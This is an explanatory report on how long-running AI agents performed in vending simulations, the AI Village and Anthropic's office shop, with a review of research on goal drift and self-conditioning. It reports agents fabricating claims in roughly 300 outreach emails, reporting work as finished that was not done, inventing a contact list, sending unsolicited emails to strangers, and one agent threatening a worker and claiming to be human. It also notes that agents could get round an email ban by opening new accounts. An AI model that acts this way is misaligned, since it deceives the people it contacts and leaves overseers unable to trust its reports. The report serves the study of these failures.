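All fifteen agent runs finished with more than the starting 40,000 yuan, so every model could run a profitable business. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, by 47% on average, and it did so in all three of its runs. None of the other models' twelve runs beat the program, so bad luck in one or two runs can't explain their low averages, even for Kimi K3, whose results varied most.

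The agents mostly failed at keeping routine work consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock, but it left machines empty on a quarter of machine-days. A DeepSeek agent paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned only 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than the warehouse had, and corrected the order after an error message. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them again. It had a notebook for such lessons, but the correction evidently didn't carry over, much as Claudius went back to offering discount codes after agreeing to stop.

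The agents' businesses didn't grow faster with experience either. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly near the end than near the start, though changes in season and stock levels could explain some of the slowdown.

The test used only one simulated world, and its five models didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Opus model. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek, for roughly 2.9 times the growth. A sensible owner would probably let the program handle routine orders and use the model for tasks a formula can't do, such as answering a supplier's email.

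### What the simulated shop leaves out

A model could score very well in these simulations and still give away a PlayStation in a live shop, because the simulated customers don't try very hard to get free goods. In AutoVend and the first Vending-Bench, they can only buy or not buy. Vending-Bench 2 adds complaints and refund requests, but no customer like the reporter who sent more than 140 messages to talk the newsroom shop's agent into a giveaway. By August 2025, more than 500 people were using Andon Labs' live machines. These customers could share tricks that worked, forge documents and come back the next day with a new story.

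Andon Labs is trying to close some of this gap by turning the operating records of its live businesses into repeatable tests, as described in AI Engineer (2026), the page for Petersson's conference talk. For example, it replayed the late employee's case with seven models. A replay can present the same difficult customer to every model, but the customer's messages are recorded, so they can't include a new argument when the first one fails.

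Physical work is also far too reliable in the simulations. The second agent in Vending-Bench stocks the machine whenever the goods are there, and AutoVend reduces a visit to a fee on working days. Neither simulation includes drinks put in the wrong slot, theft from the fridge or a shop that opens 91 minutes late. Every tool the simulated agent has fits the job, so it doesn't have to notice missing equipment, such as a kitchen without a stove.

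The simulations leave out almost all of the law. They contain no employees with rights, food inspectors or tax returns. In the arena, an agent can report a rival's unfair behaviour to the management, but otherwise the members of a price cartel risk only that one of them will break it. In the United States, price-fixing is a crime, and customers can sue the companies that do it. An agent trained or chosen for its arena balance would learn nothing about these costs from the benchmark, and its owner would have to pay them in a real shop.

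## What have the agents of AI Village accomplished?

In 2025 the agents of AI Village raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to a park to hear a story the agents had written, and made about $200 from merchandise. They also gained 98 newsletter subscribers and recruited 39 people for an experiment that could not have answered its research question. Humans helped with much of this, and many of the donors, customers and readers already followed the project. When the organisers repeated the charity goal in 2026 with far more capable models, the agents raised $510.

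### Forty actions at a time

Each agent has its own Linux computer with full internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a place in a group chat. After each click or other action, the scaffold adds a new screenshot to the prompt, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. Every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to write down anything worth keeping. The note goes into the agent's memory, which carries over from one goal to the next, and the agent starts a fresh session.

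An agent can search the Village's history by asking another model, which reads the old chat and answers. But the agent first has to realise that it has forgotten something. According to Binksmith, agents sometimes drop any mention of their Twitter account from their notes and never tweet again.

The organisers assign the goals, now usually a new one each Monday, and typically send one to four more messages a week. The scaffold repeats the current goal in the prompt. Until the summer of 2025, anyone watching could also write in the chat. Binksmith says the early agents needed this because they were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do.

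The Village began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours each weekday. It had seven agents that summer, about ten by the end of the year and more than 15 by June 2026, when they were working four hours each weekday at a cost of around $10,000 a month. The Village had been active for about 1,100 hours by mid-June 2026, based on roughly 600 hours in 2025 and 24 weeks of 20 hours after that. This is about a tenth of the elapsed time and equals about 27 forty-hour working weeks.

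### Five results from 2025

The hours for the first four goals below come from AI Digest's public timeline, which gives the group's running time without multiplying it by the number of agents. The newsletter figure is based on an assumed four hours a day for a week.

| Goal | Elapsed days | Active hours | Result | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | 38 | 66 | $1,984 | Advice in chat; viewers gave most of the money |
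| Celebrate a story with 100 people | 34 | 48 | 23 people came | A livestreamer, a volunteer host and advice in chat |
| Run competing merchandise stores | 20 | 31 | About $200 | Chat open for part of the time |
| Run an experiment on people | 12 | 36 | 39 participants, no control condition | Organisers stopped misleading claims to participants |
| Write a newsletter | 7 | About 20 | 98 subscribers for the most popular one | Viewers were often the audience |

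The four agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, two health charities. They raised about $30 per active hour, or $7.50 per agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the fundraising. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap* credits it with setting up the donation page, running a Twitter account, sending out a press release and answering questions from the public. The other agents contributed much less. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the organisers couldn't work out.

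People in the chat both helped and hindered the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an email address while trying to thank donors, and a person had to explain that it didn't exist. Other visitors persuaded agents to watch cat videos or give maths lessons in Spanish.

The agents wrote an interactive story, a set of slides and a sign-up form for the event, but made little progress in finding a venue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they sent eight emails to venues in 26 days. One venue would have cost $7,500, and the agents had no money. The organisers eventually told them to drop the search and pick a park.

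The agents had more success recruiting a host. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted a request the day before, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she got a reply 15 minutes later with the exact meeting point, the times, her duties and an expected attendance of 20 to 25, which turned out to be right. The agents could manage the details of an event once someone had settled the location, but it isn't clear that they would have settled it themselves.

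The merchandise stores used Printful, a service that makes and ships an item after a customer orders it, so the agents couldn't be left with unsold stock. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126. Tekofsky describes the $200 as sales, but it looks more like total profit, since she puts the competitors at about $40 each and one of the four agents never managed to list a product, which makes the sum roughly $200. Each t-shirt came in only one size because the agents hadn't understood Printful's interface.

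The experiment was meant to test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it, by showing different personalities to different groups and comparing their answers. The agents planned for 126 responses and got 39, though finding that many volunteers was an achievement. They then found that they had spent two weeks on the study without building the different versions, so even 126 responses would have given them nothing to compare.

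### Customers who were already watching

The agents already have an audience, whereas people who start a charity campaign or a newsletter usually have to find one. People watch the agents work live on a public website, and the organisers promote that work through their own newsletter, Twitter account and Discord server. People who enjoy watching AI agents are also unusually likely to want a t-shirt designed by one.

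The newsletter's later growth fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers during the week of the goal but had only 106 by Tekofsky's review in early February 2026. The agent had moved on to other goals, so slower growth was to be expected, but the newsletter evidently wasn't spreading much by itself.

The agents had far less success with people who weren't already interested. In autumn 2025 they emailed charities and other non-profits to promote a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. Only one organisation answered, and two of its staff separately turned them down. The campaign produced no confirmed users. Many of the emails never arrived, so this isn't a fair measure of how strangers would respond, but it is the nearest thing to a trial without an already interested audience.

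The organisers could measure the effect of the audience by using one link on the Village's own channels and another in the agents' outside promotion. Counting the donors or customers who arrived through each link would show how many the agents had found themselves.

### Nearly twice the pace

Models released late in 2025 did better in the Village than those it started with. Tekofsky reports that o3 regularly abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 had not. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave up and once believed it was trapped, but Gemini 3 Pro carried on after setbacks. She also found that the later agents tended to be more truthful and stay on task longer, though they often became less effective after finishing the obvious jobs.

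Her figures for Claude are less convincing because they measure how much the agents did, not how well they did it. Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet 3.7 did 8 of each. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the organisers' tally from the end of the chess tournament. Opus 4.5 had three losses and no wins, and Sonnet 3.7 hadn't finished a game, so most of the matches in her figures must have been incomplete. The only wins by checkmate came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess program, choose their moves.

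Opus 4.5 was probably the better agent, since it could at least finish a game. But "nearly double the pace" doesn't mean it achieved twice as much.

### Better models, less money

On 2 April 2026, the Village's first anniversary, the organisers again asked a group of agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could for it. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders. The team started with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two more models joined near the end.

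| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Elapsed days | 38 | 23 |
| Active hours | 66 | 93 |
| Raised per active hour | $30.06 | $5.48 |
| Could viewers write in the chat? | Yes | No |

AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that the 2026 fundraiser drew 17 donors, who gave an average of $30 each. The agents built a 29-page website, two games and two videos, far more than the 2025 team did.

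*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the fall in donations mainly to the audience. Viewers gave most of the money raised in 2025, but fewer people were excited to follow the second campaign. Viewers could no longer join the chat, and an AI agent raising money was less of a novelty by then.

The agents also advertised mostly to other AI agents, which were very unlikely to have any money. They had spent the previous week on websites built for AI agents. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site.

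For the first 12 days the agents also had the wrong target, because they thought the 2025 team had raised $232. They were celebrating having beaten it when Binksmith told them the real total. The correction didn't help much, even though the low target might have made them complacent. They had raised $300 by then, about $25 a day, and raised about $21 a day afterwards.

Unlike in 2025, the agents were also banned from sending people unsolicited messages. An agent posting as gemini-3-1-pro (2026) described this as a "strict rule" in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. The ban may have reduced the number of donors, but it probably doesn't explain most of the $1,474 shortfall, since the first team had relied on people who were already watching. The shrinking audience remains the best explanation, although the organisers haven't published a breakdown of how donors found either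 campaign.

A viewer known as Minuteandone contributed a surprising amount to the second campaign without access to the chat. GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. The viewer also reported broken links, suggested making a game, and objected that a thank-you letter generator was misleading because the agents hadn't written the letters. The agents fixed the problems quickly once the viewer pointed them out.

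A repeat of the event goal in June 2026 also drew fewer people. This time the agents had a $1,000 budget and a week of Schiavo's time as a professional organiser. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that more than 70 people signed up and 15 came. Schiavo found two possible venues, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening on site. The agents were better at preparing the event than the year before, taking six days instead of 34 and producing working web apps for the guests.

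The agents' scaffold caused problems during the live event. Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its first cue because it was condensing its memory. A delay like that hardly matters when an agent is building a website, but it is a long wait for an audience. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently gave three different wrong answers.

### Existence proofs

Tekofsky calls the Village's results existence proofs. She means that the 2025 campaign, for example, shows a team of agents could raise $1,984 with those viewers and that much help, but not how often another team would. The $510 that the 2026 agents raised also doesn't prove they couldn't have raised more, and Tekofsky rejects the idea that the older models were better fundraisers.

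The difficulty is partly that the Village has usually run only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory. During the merchandise competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing buttons and recorded the failures in its notes as software bugs. It then treated the next miss as further evidence of bugs. A fresh copy might have attributed the misses to its own clicking and listed a product within an hour. To test this, the organisers would have to start several copies with empty memories and give them all the same store.

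The agents have made more than a year of records available to researchers. Researchers can use them to find out, for example, how often a particular agent exaggerated its results, but not what a second copy of the same agent would have done.

### One agent or the whole group?

The organisers have given a few of the Village's goals to one agent working alone. According to Tekofsky, the single agent was typically about as effective as the whole group, which would mean the other agents added little. She gives no figures and doesn't name the goals, so this is an informal finding.

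AI Village reports that in the first charity campaign, the agents duplicated work on tracking donations and often spent so much time on documents and progress trackers that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. One agent's mistake could also waste the whole team's time. When o3 invented a contact list for the 2025 event, the team spent more than eight hours looking for it.

Sharing information helped agents in a contest to complete as many online games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found. Groups seem to be much more useful when their members try different things and copy what works than when they all work on the same document.

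The organisers also tested whether their scaffold was limiting the models' performance. They added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and ran it in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with agents. Binksmith says they noticed no major difference between the two copies over four months. They judged this by impression, and both scaffolds were designed for general use, so the test can't rule out large gains from specialised tools, such as the ones that showed Claudius what its stock had cost.

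### Three hundred emails

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to non-profits and games journalists. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

The worst claims began when Heifer International, a charity that works against hunger and poverty, declined to use the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the refusal but added that the charity had "validated" the tool by looking at it. Over dozens of emails, the agents turned this into a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Claude Opus 4.1 had also received a refusal, and its memory contained both the refusal and the supposed validation. The agents next promoted a puzzle game and wrote testimonials from invented teachers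 who supposedly used it in class.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, also in the Village, sent seven emails, all of them truthful. The Claude models may have been more prone to exaggerate. However, Tekofsky noticed that agents in the puzzle-game campaign usually sent five to ten emails before their claims became inaccurate, so Gemini may have stopped before reaching that point.

The organisers let the agents keep emailing strangers. In the week before Christmas, the organisers asked them to do as many acts of kindness as they could, counting only those that recipients confirmed they appreciated. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers and academics, but they counted each act once they had verified that the email was sent. Their count had reached 157 by Christmas Day, according to AI Digest's summary, which a Claude model wrote and may contain errors. The summary mentions one confirmed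 warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs.

One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed how it happened from the Village's public data. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the record of a code change, then wrote and sent the email over several short sessions, all within about six minutes. Pike responded publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, replied "Stop." to the email he received. The programmer Dan Abramov asked the agents to tell the whole Village that spamming people isn't kindness.

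Willison argued that the organisers' earlier account of the 300 emails missed the point by concentrating on the false claims. He objected to letting agents write to strangers without a person checking first. The email to Pike supports his argument, because it praised work Pike had actually done and was still unwelcome. Binksmith replied that the time wasted was probably minimal, but accepted that the team should have acted during the poverty goal, two months earlier.

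On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to other people's software instead, and within 40 minutes Binksmith had also ruled out unsolicited comments and code changes on GitHub. According to AI Digest, the agents accepted both rules immediately. They wrote a guide to kindness based on consent, then built a web form where people could ask for help.

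By April 2026 the organisers had replaced the outright ban on emails with an approval system. An agent that wants to contact a stranger or post on a website meant for people must submit the recipient and the text, and the organisers approve it only if they think the message will be of substantial value to that person. Replies and messages to AI agents outside the Village need no approval. The system still depends on the agents' cooperation, because even if the organisers took away their email accounts, an agent could, as Willison pointed out, use its browser to sign up for a free one.

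## Why do agents abandon goals and lose track of the facts over weeks?

Agents that run for weeks go wrong largely because they record mistakes in their notes as fact and later treat the notes as evidence. When an agent starts a new session, its notes are often its only account of earlier ones, so it builds on any error they contain. In AI Village, one agent came to believe it was trapped in its computer and a whole team searched for a list that didn't exist because of such errors. Models released since late 2025 stick to a goal much better, but several of them still pick up errors from the history in their prompt.

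### Weeks of spreadsheets

Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 often neglected their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. When the agents had to test themselves on a benchmark, o3 took charge of the document tracking everyone's progress and filled it in instead of doing the tasks. During the gaming contest, it logged software bugs.

o3 probably kept returning to the side job because of its notes. Forgetting doesn't explain this, since the scaffold repeats the current goal in the prompt. Suppose o3 opens a tracker on Monday and ends the session with a note that two agents' rows are still missing. The next session starts with a broad goal, to complete as many games as possible, and a note about a specific unfinished job. A game is slow work for an agent that struggles to click on things, and it may end with nothing to report. Filling in two rows takes a few minutes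 and visibly succeeds, so o3 does that and ends this session with another note about the tracker.

Agents also tend to finish the concrete part of a goal and neglect the rest. In November 2025 the organisers told them to start a Substack newsletter and "join the blogosphere". Ten agents set up newsletters, but *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes their progress on joining the blogosphere as spottier.

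It isn't clear that o3's habit was goal drift, a gradual move away from a goal. If o3 opened a spreadsheet in the first hour of every new goal, it had a stable preference for spreadsheets. The Village's public records could settle this by showing whether o3 spent more of its time on spreadsheets as each goal went on.

Changing the model had more effect than correcting it. GPT-5.2 didn't have the habit, and the organisers eventually removed o3, though mainly because it kept spreading false information.

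### Gemini's broken computer

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to list a product for most of two weeks in the merchandise competition because it kept recording its own missed clicks as software bugs. A missed click looks like a click on a broken button, because nothing happens on the screen in either case. Each bug in its notes made another bug seem the obvious explanation for the next miss.

A made-up calculation shows how quickly such a belief can grow. Say Gemini starts with a one in ten chance that its computer is faulty, or odds of 1 to 9. If bad aim and bad software are equally likely to make a click do nothing, a failed click should leave the odds unchanged. But if Gemini records five failed clicks as bugs and then treats each note as a confirmed fault that doubles the odds, they rise to 32 to 9, or a 78% chance.

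Some faults may have been real, which would have made the belief harder to give up. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that during a free week in June 2025, Gemini accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support. It then debugged Firefox for three days until it fixed a problem with its interface. A Claude model wrote this summary, so it may contain mistakes.

Gemini also published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The organisers fixed its computer and talked with it until it seemed better, but in 2026 the belief came back in a more extreme form. Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed to prove that an intelligent adversary was working against it through the system.

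AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts that this time the organisers asked the other agents to help over the group chat. Two Claude Opus models suggested that Gemini might be wrong. Two GPT models urged it not to dismantle its firewall, as it wanted to do, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it that the adversary was imaginary. Gemini then proposed proving its case with Firestarter, a network tool abandoned in 2005, but dropped the idea when the others objected. It followed their advice to leave the firewall alone and concluded that everything worked, nine minutes after the exchange began.

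The other agents could help partly because they didn't share Gemini's notes, so they had less reason to interpret a missed click as an attack. Gemini also now had a result that contradicted its notes. It saved the correction to its stored memory, which had earlier preserved the false belief, and the correction was still there a week later.

Gemini went back to working on the Village's goals but was no better at them. It still clicked in the wrong places and now blamed software bugs instead of an enemy. The other agents had talked it out of believing in an enemy but hadn't made its clicking more accurate, so it could easily build up a new list of supposed software faults. This was also a single recovery with no comparison case, and clearing Gemini's memory might have worked just as well.

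### Ninety-three contacts

The contact list that o3 invented for the 2025 event supposedly had 93 entries. The other agents believed it existed, and each agent lost more than eight hours to it. For four agents, that is over 32 hours, about a sixth of the time the group spent on the event.

In a group chat, a claim can become more convincing just because agents repeat it. If one agent offers to find the list and another plans the invitations around it, a third reads two messages that assume the list exists, although both rely on o3's claim. Each agent may also save the claim to its own memory, where it can remain after o3 stops mentioning it. Claudius and Seymour Cash similarly reinforced each other's excitement in their overnight exchanges.

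Tekofsky suspects that o3 fills gaps with plausible placeholders and later forgets that it invented them. For a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe. When o3 had a fresh memory file and got stuck creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up username and password. If it later shortened its notes, it could easily keep the username but drop the word "placeholder". Tekofsky compared o3 with the other models in the Village and found that only o3 had this habit.

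Checking the original source can stop a false claim from spreading. Viewers asked the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should keep leading the event, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position. A false claim that a list exists is harder to disprove, because an agent that can't find the list may have looked in the wrong folder.

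### Finished on paper

Agents also recorded work as finished when they had done little or none of it. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests but had done only a fraction of them. For some it had written only a description, and for others it had built a web page with no working functions. Opus 4.1 reported that it was winning at Mahjong, though it never matched a piece. Sonnet 3.7 said it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, but it had no robot and had run no tests.

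A false report of completion does most of its harm later, because the agent has no reason to reopen the task in its next session if its notes list it as complete. The agent moves on to work that depends on the missing part, or repeats the claim to someone else. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails for its shop and set up an Instagram page, but a fan eventually emailed to point out that it had done neither.

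*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found the same behaviour in controlled tests. When agents couldn't complete a task, they often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without saying so, and still gave a confident answer. Several models created a file themselves and presented it as a successful download. The users' instructions were harmless and never encouraged lying. Agents can therefore start making false reports without months of memory or a group chat, although both can help a false report last.

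### Sixty-four cases in 109,000 summaries

In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the organisers hadn't noticed any case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the reasoning that agents write before they act, and Tekofsky reports that they found 64 such cases. These agents planned to make something up, then reported fake web addresses or actions they had not taken.

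That is about one case in 1,700 summaries. The share of reports that were false could be higher, because many of the summaries presumably cover ordinary steps, such as opening a page, in which the agent reports nothing.

The count also leaves out every falsehood told without a stated intention to deceive. When Sonnet 3.7 invented user figures for the puzzle game, its reasoning mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". o3 often forgot that its data was fake, and an agent that has forgotten this can repeat the data without intending to deceive anyone. Most of the Claude agents' roughly 300 outreach emails contained false claims, but Tekofsky found no declared intention to lie in those cases. There were more than 150 such emails, over twice the number of cases in the review.

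The reviewers worked from summaries, which can omit a revealing sentence, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its answer. The 64 cases are good evidence that some agents deliberately fabricated results, but they can't show how often agents reported something false. To estimate that, the organisers could pick a random sample of claims from the chat and check each against the record of what the agent did.

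### Four radio stations

The organisers of AI Village have usually run only one copy of each model, so it's hard to separate a model's habits from the effects of its history there. Andon Labs' radio stations offer a closer comparison between models. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that results ranged from "competent to unhinged" when Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each got the same starting prompt, $20 and full control of a station. The models chose the music and programmes, managed the money, dealt with listeners and had to find their own sponsors.

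All four stations started with the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why their results differed. The models may explain only part of the difference, because what a station broadcasts in its first weeks can influence what it does later. Two copies of the same model might also have produced very different results, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs did in the first Vending-Bench. Researchers can separate the effect of the model from the effect of its history by giving the same model different histories.

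### Can a bad history change an agent's goal?

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage investments for a fictional firm. The instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit, while simulated news and emails favoured a conflicting one, such as cutting carbon emissions. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change goals.

The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the share of its budget that an agent put into the right stocks with and without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions described the goal as the agents' "one and only goal".

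Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal under the simpler instructions. Messages also worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, for example by mentioning pension funds that needed the money, than when they bluntly demanded a change. This fits the idea that training Claude to be helpful contributed to Claudius's discounts.

A harder version of the test required agents to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of its 240 runs, including those with a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

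To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense sentences, drift increased with the number of these sentences. This suggests that the agents were continuing a pattern in their own replies. But an agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools, so it scores as drifting even if its goal hasn't changed. The researchers consider the result only suggestive.

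In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which stuck to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from that goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which write out their reasoning before they act, did better. They usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

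In this experiment, if an agent has invested all its money, its drift score is the share in the wrong stocks. Suppose a model inherits $8 million in the wrong stocks and invests $1 million a quarter in the right ones. After ten quarters, $8 million of its $18 million is still in the wrong stocks, so it scores 0.44 even though every purchase was correct. It could have reached zero in the first quarter by selling the old stocks. Most models failed to do this when they took over after a longer test with a change of goal, despite instructions to use the whole budget. Some inherited drift is therefore a failure to sell what the previous agent bought, and the model may still know its goal.

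An agent's history can also keep it from adopting a new goal. Menon and colleagues changed agents' instructions from pursuing profit to cutting emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the thinking version of Sonnet usually switched. Agents in AI Village face a similar situation, since they regularly get a new goal but keep their old memories.

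These effects depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents only had to put patients in order, nearly all the models recovered after being given a history in which an agent had drifted from its goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found drift in more realistic programming tasks and identified the model's values, outside pressure and accumulated context as possible causes.

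### Copying one's own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model got a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "table" is 12 and "green" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

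Sinha and colleagues then changed the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long histories, and very large ones were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning can make errors accumulate quickly. Suppose a model starts with a 2% chance of an error at each step, and each past error adds one percentage point to that chance. It will average about 13 errors in 200 steps, compared with 4 if the chance stays at 2%.

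Thinking models didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites this result and adds that models could keep a written counter even when they failed to keep a running total, since a counter only requires adding one.

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had this problem even though both are thinking models. In the adding task, a model can ignore the wrong totals and calculate the right one from the words and numbers still in its prompt. Gemini was relying on its notes, so it had no similar way to check where it had clicked the week before.

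*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) comes closer to Gemini's situation by having an agent read from and write to its own memory. The share of false records reached 99% without any attacker. Apart from any in the starting records, the agent wrote every false entry itself, based on what it had read. Marking records as reliable would have helped only if the marks matched the truth, which they didn't in this experiment.

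The newest models Menon and colleagues tested for drift, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in autumn 2025, so their experiments don't show whether later models have the same weaknesses. Less controlled runs suggest that some 2026 models do. In AutoVend, GLM-5.3-Flash corrected its impossible stock requests, then repeated them five days later. Fortune's purchasing agent, Vendo, recorded items as bought when they weren't. Neither run shows how common such errors are.

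### What a correction has to change

In the non-thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested, removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning, where old errors lead to new ones. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Deleting errors works less well when an agent's actions have lasting effects. Suppose the office shop's agent orders 240 bottles of ginger beer instead of 24. Deleting the mistake from its notes doesn't cancel the order, and the agent may order more. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes tests in which agents repeated a failed action most often after the failed step was deleted. Deleting the step also didn't help them complete more tasks.

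Leaving the failure in the prompt can also cause problems. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents running on small models repeat a tool request they have just seen fail, focusing on the effect of keeping the request's text in the prompt. A short note that the order was wrong and that the agent has cancelled 216 bottles may work better than deleting the mistake or keeping the full exchange.

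Correcting a mistake also requires finding it first. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people labelled every step in 2,620 agent runs and marked where each failed run first went wrong. Most failures began with errors in reasoning and planning, which current models couldn't reliably locate. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) suggests that such errors are hard to find because later steps reuse the early mistake as if it were correct, and agents tend to patch the latest problem without rechecking their initial assumptions.

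*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning without an outside check and sometimes make it worse. It also discusses the idea that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes that would be even harder for them to correct alone.

In AI Village, the corrections that worked came from a fan's email, another agent's count of the votes and advice from agents that didn't share Gemini's notes. A scaffold could automate some of these checks. For example, it could look in the outbox before saving a claim that an agent had sent an email. That would have caught Sonnet 3.7's unsent emails, but to show that o3's contact list didn't exist, the scaffold would have had to search every place the agents could have saved it.

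## Why have some agents taken themselves for humans?

Some agents have probably taken themselves for humans because they were playing a role, such as shop owner or event host. They learned language from human writing, in which people in those roles have bodies. The evidence is thin and comes from a handful of cases in 2025. In the best-documented one, Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, spent about a day claiming to be a person. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode. Saying that an agent "believed" something here means only that it spoke and planned as if it were true.

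### Sarah, a contract and a blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

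The next morning Claudius said it would deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, though its email tool couldn't send real ones.

Claudius eventually noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security in which it was told that it had been modified, as a joke, to believe it was a person. The meeting never happened, and nobody had planned a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

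Claudius came back to the truth that it was a language model through a meeting it had invented. Employees had already told it this plainly, and it had responded with alarm. It also left a note from the invented meeting that someone had tampered with its beliefs, which a later session could have read as fact.

### Events they meant to attend

The agents in AI Village had no bodies and no budget for rooms. Tekofsky reports that early in 2025 they still occasionally planned events and experiments that they would attend in person. AI Village's *Research Robots* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented rooms and time slots for face-to-face sessions in the study of AI personality and trust.

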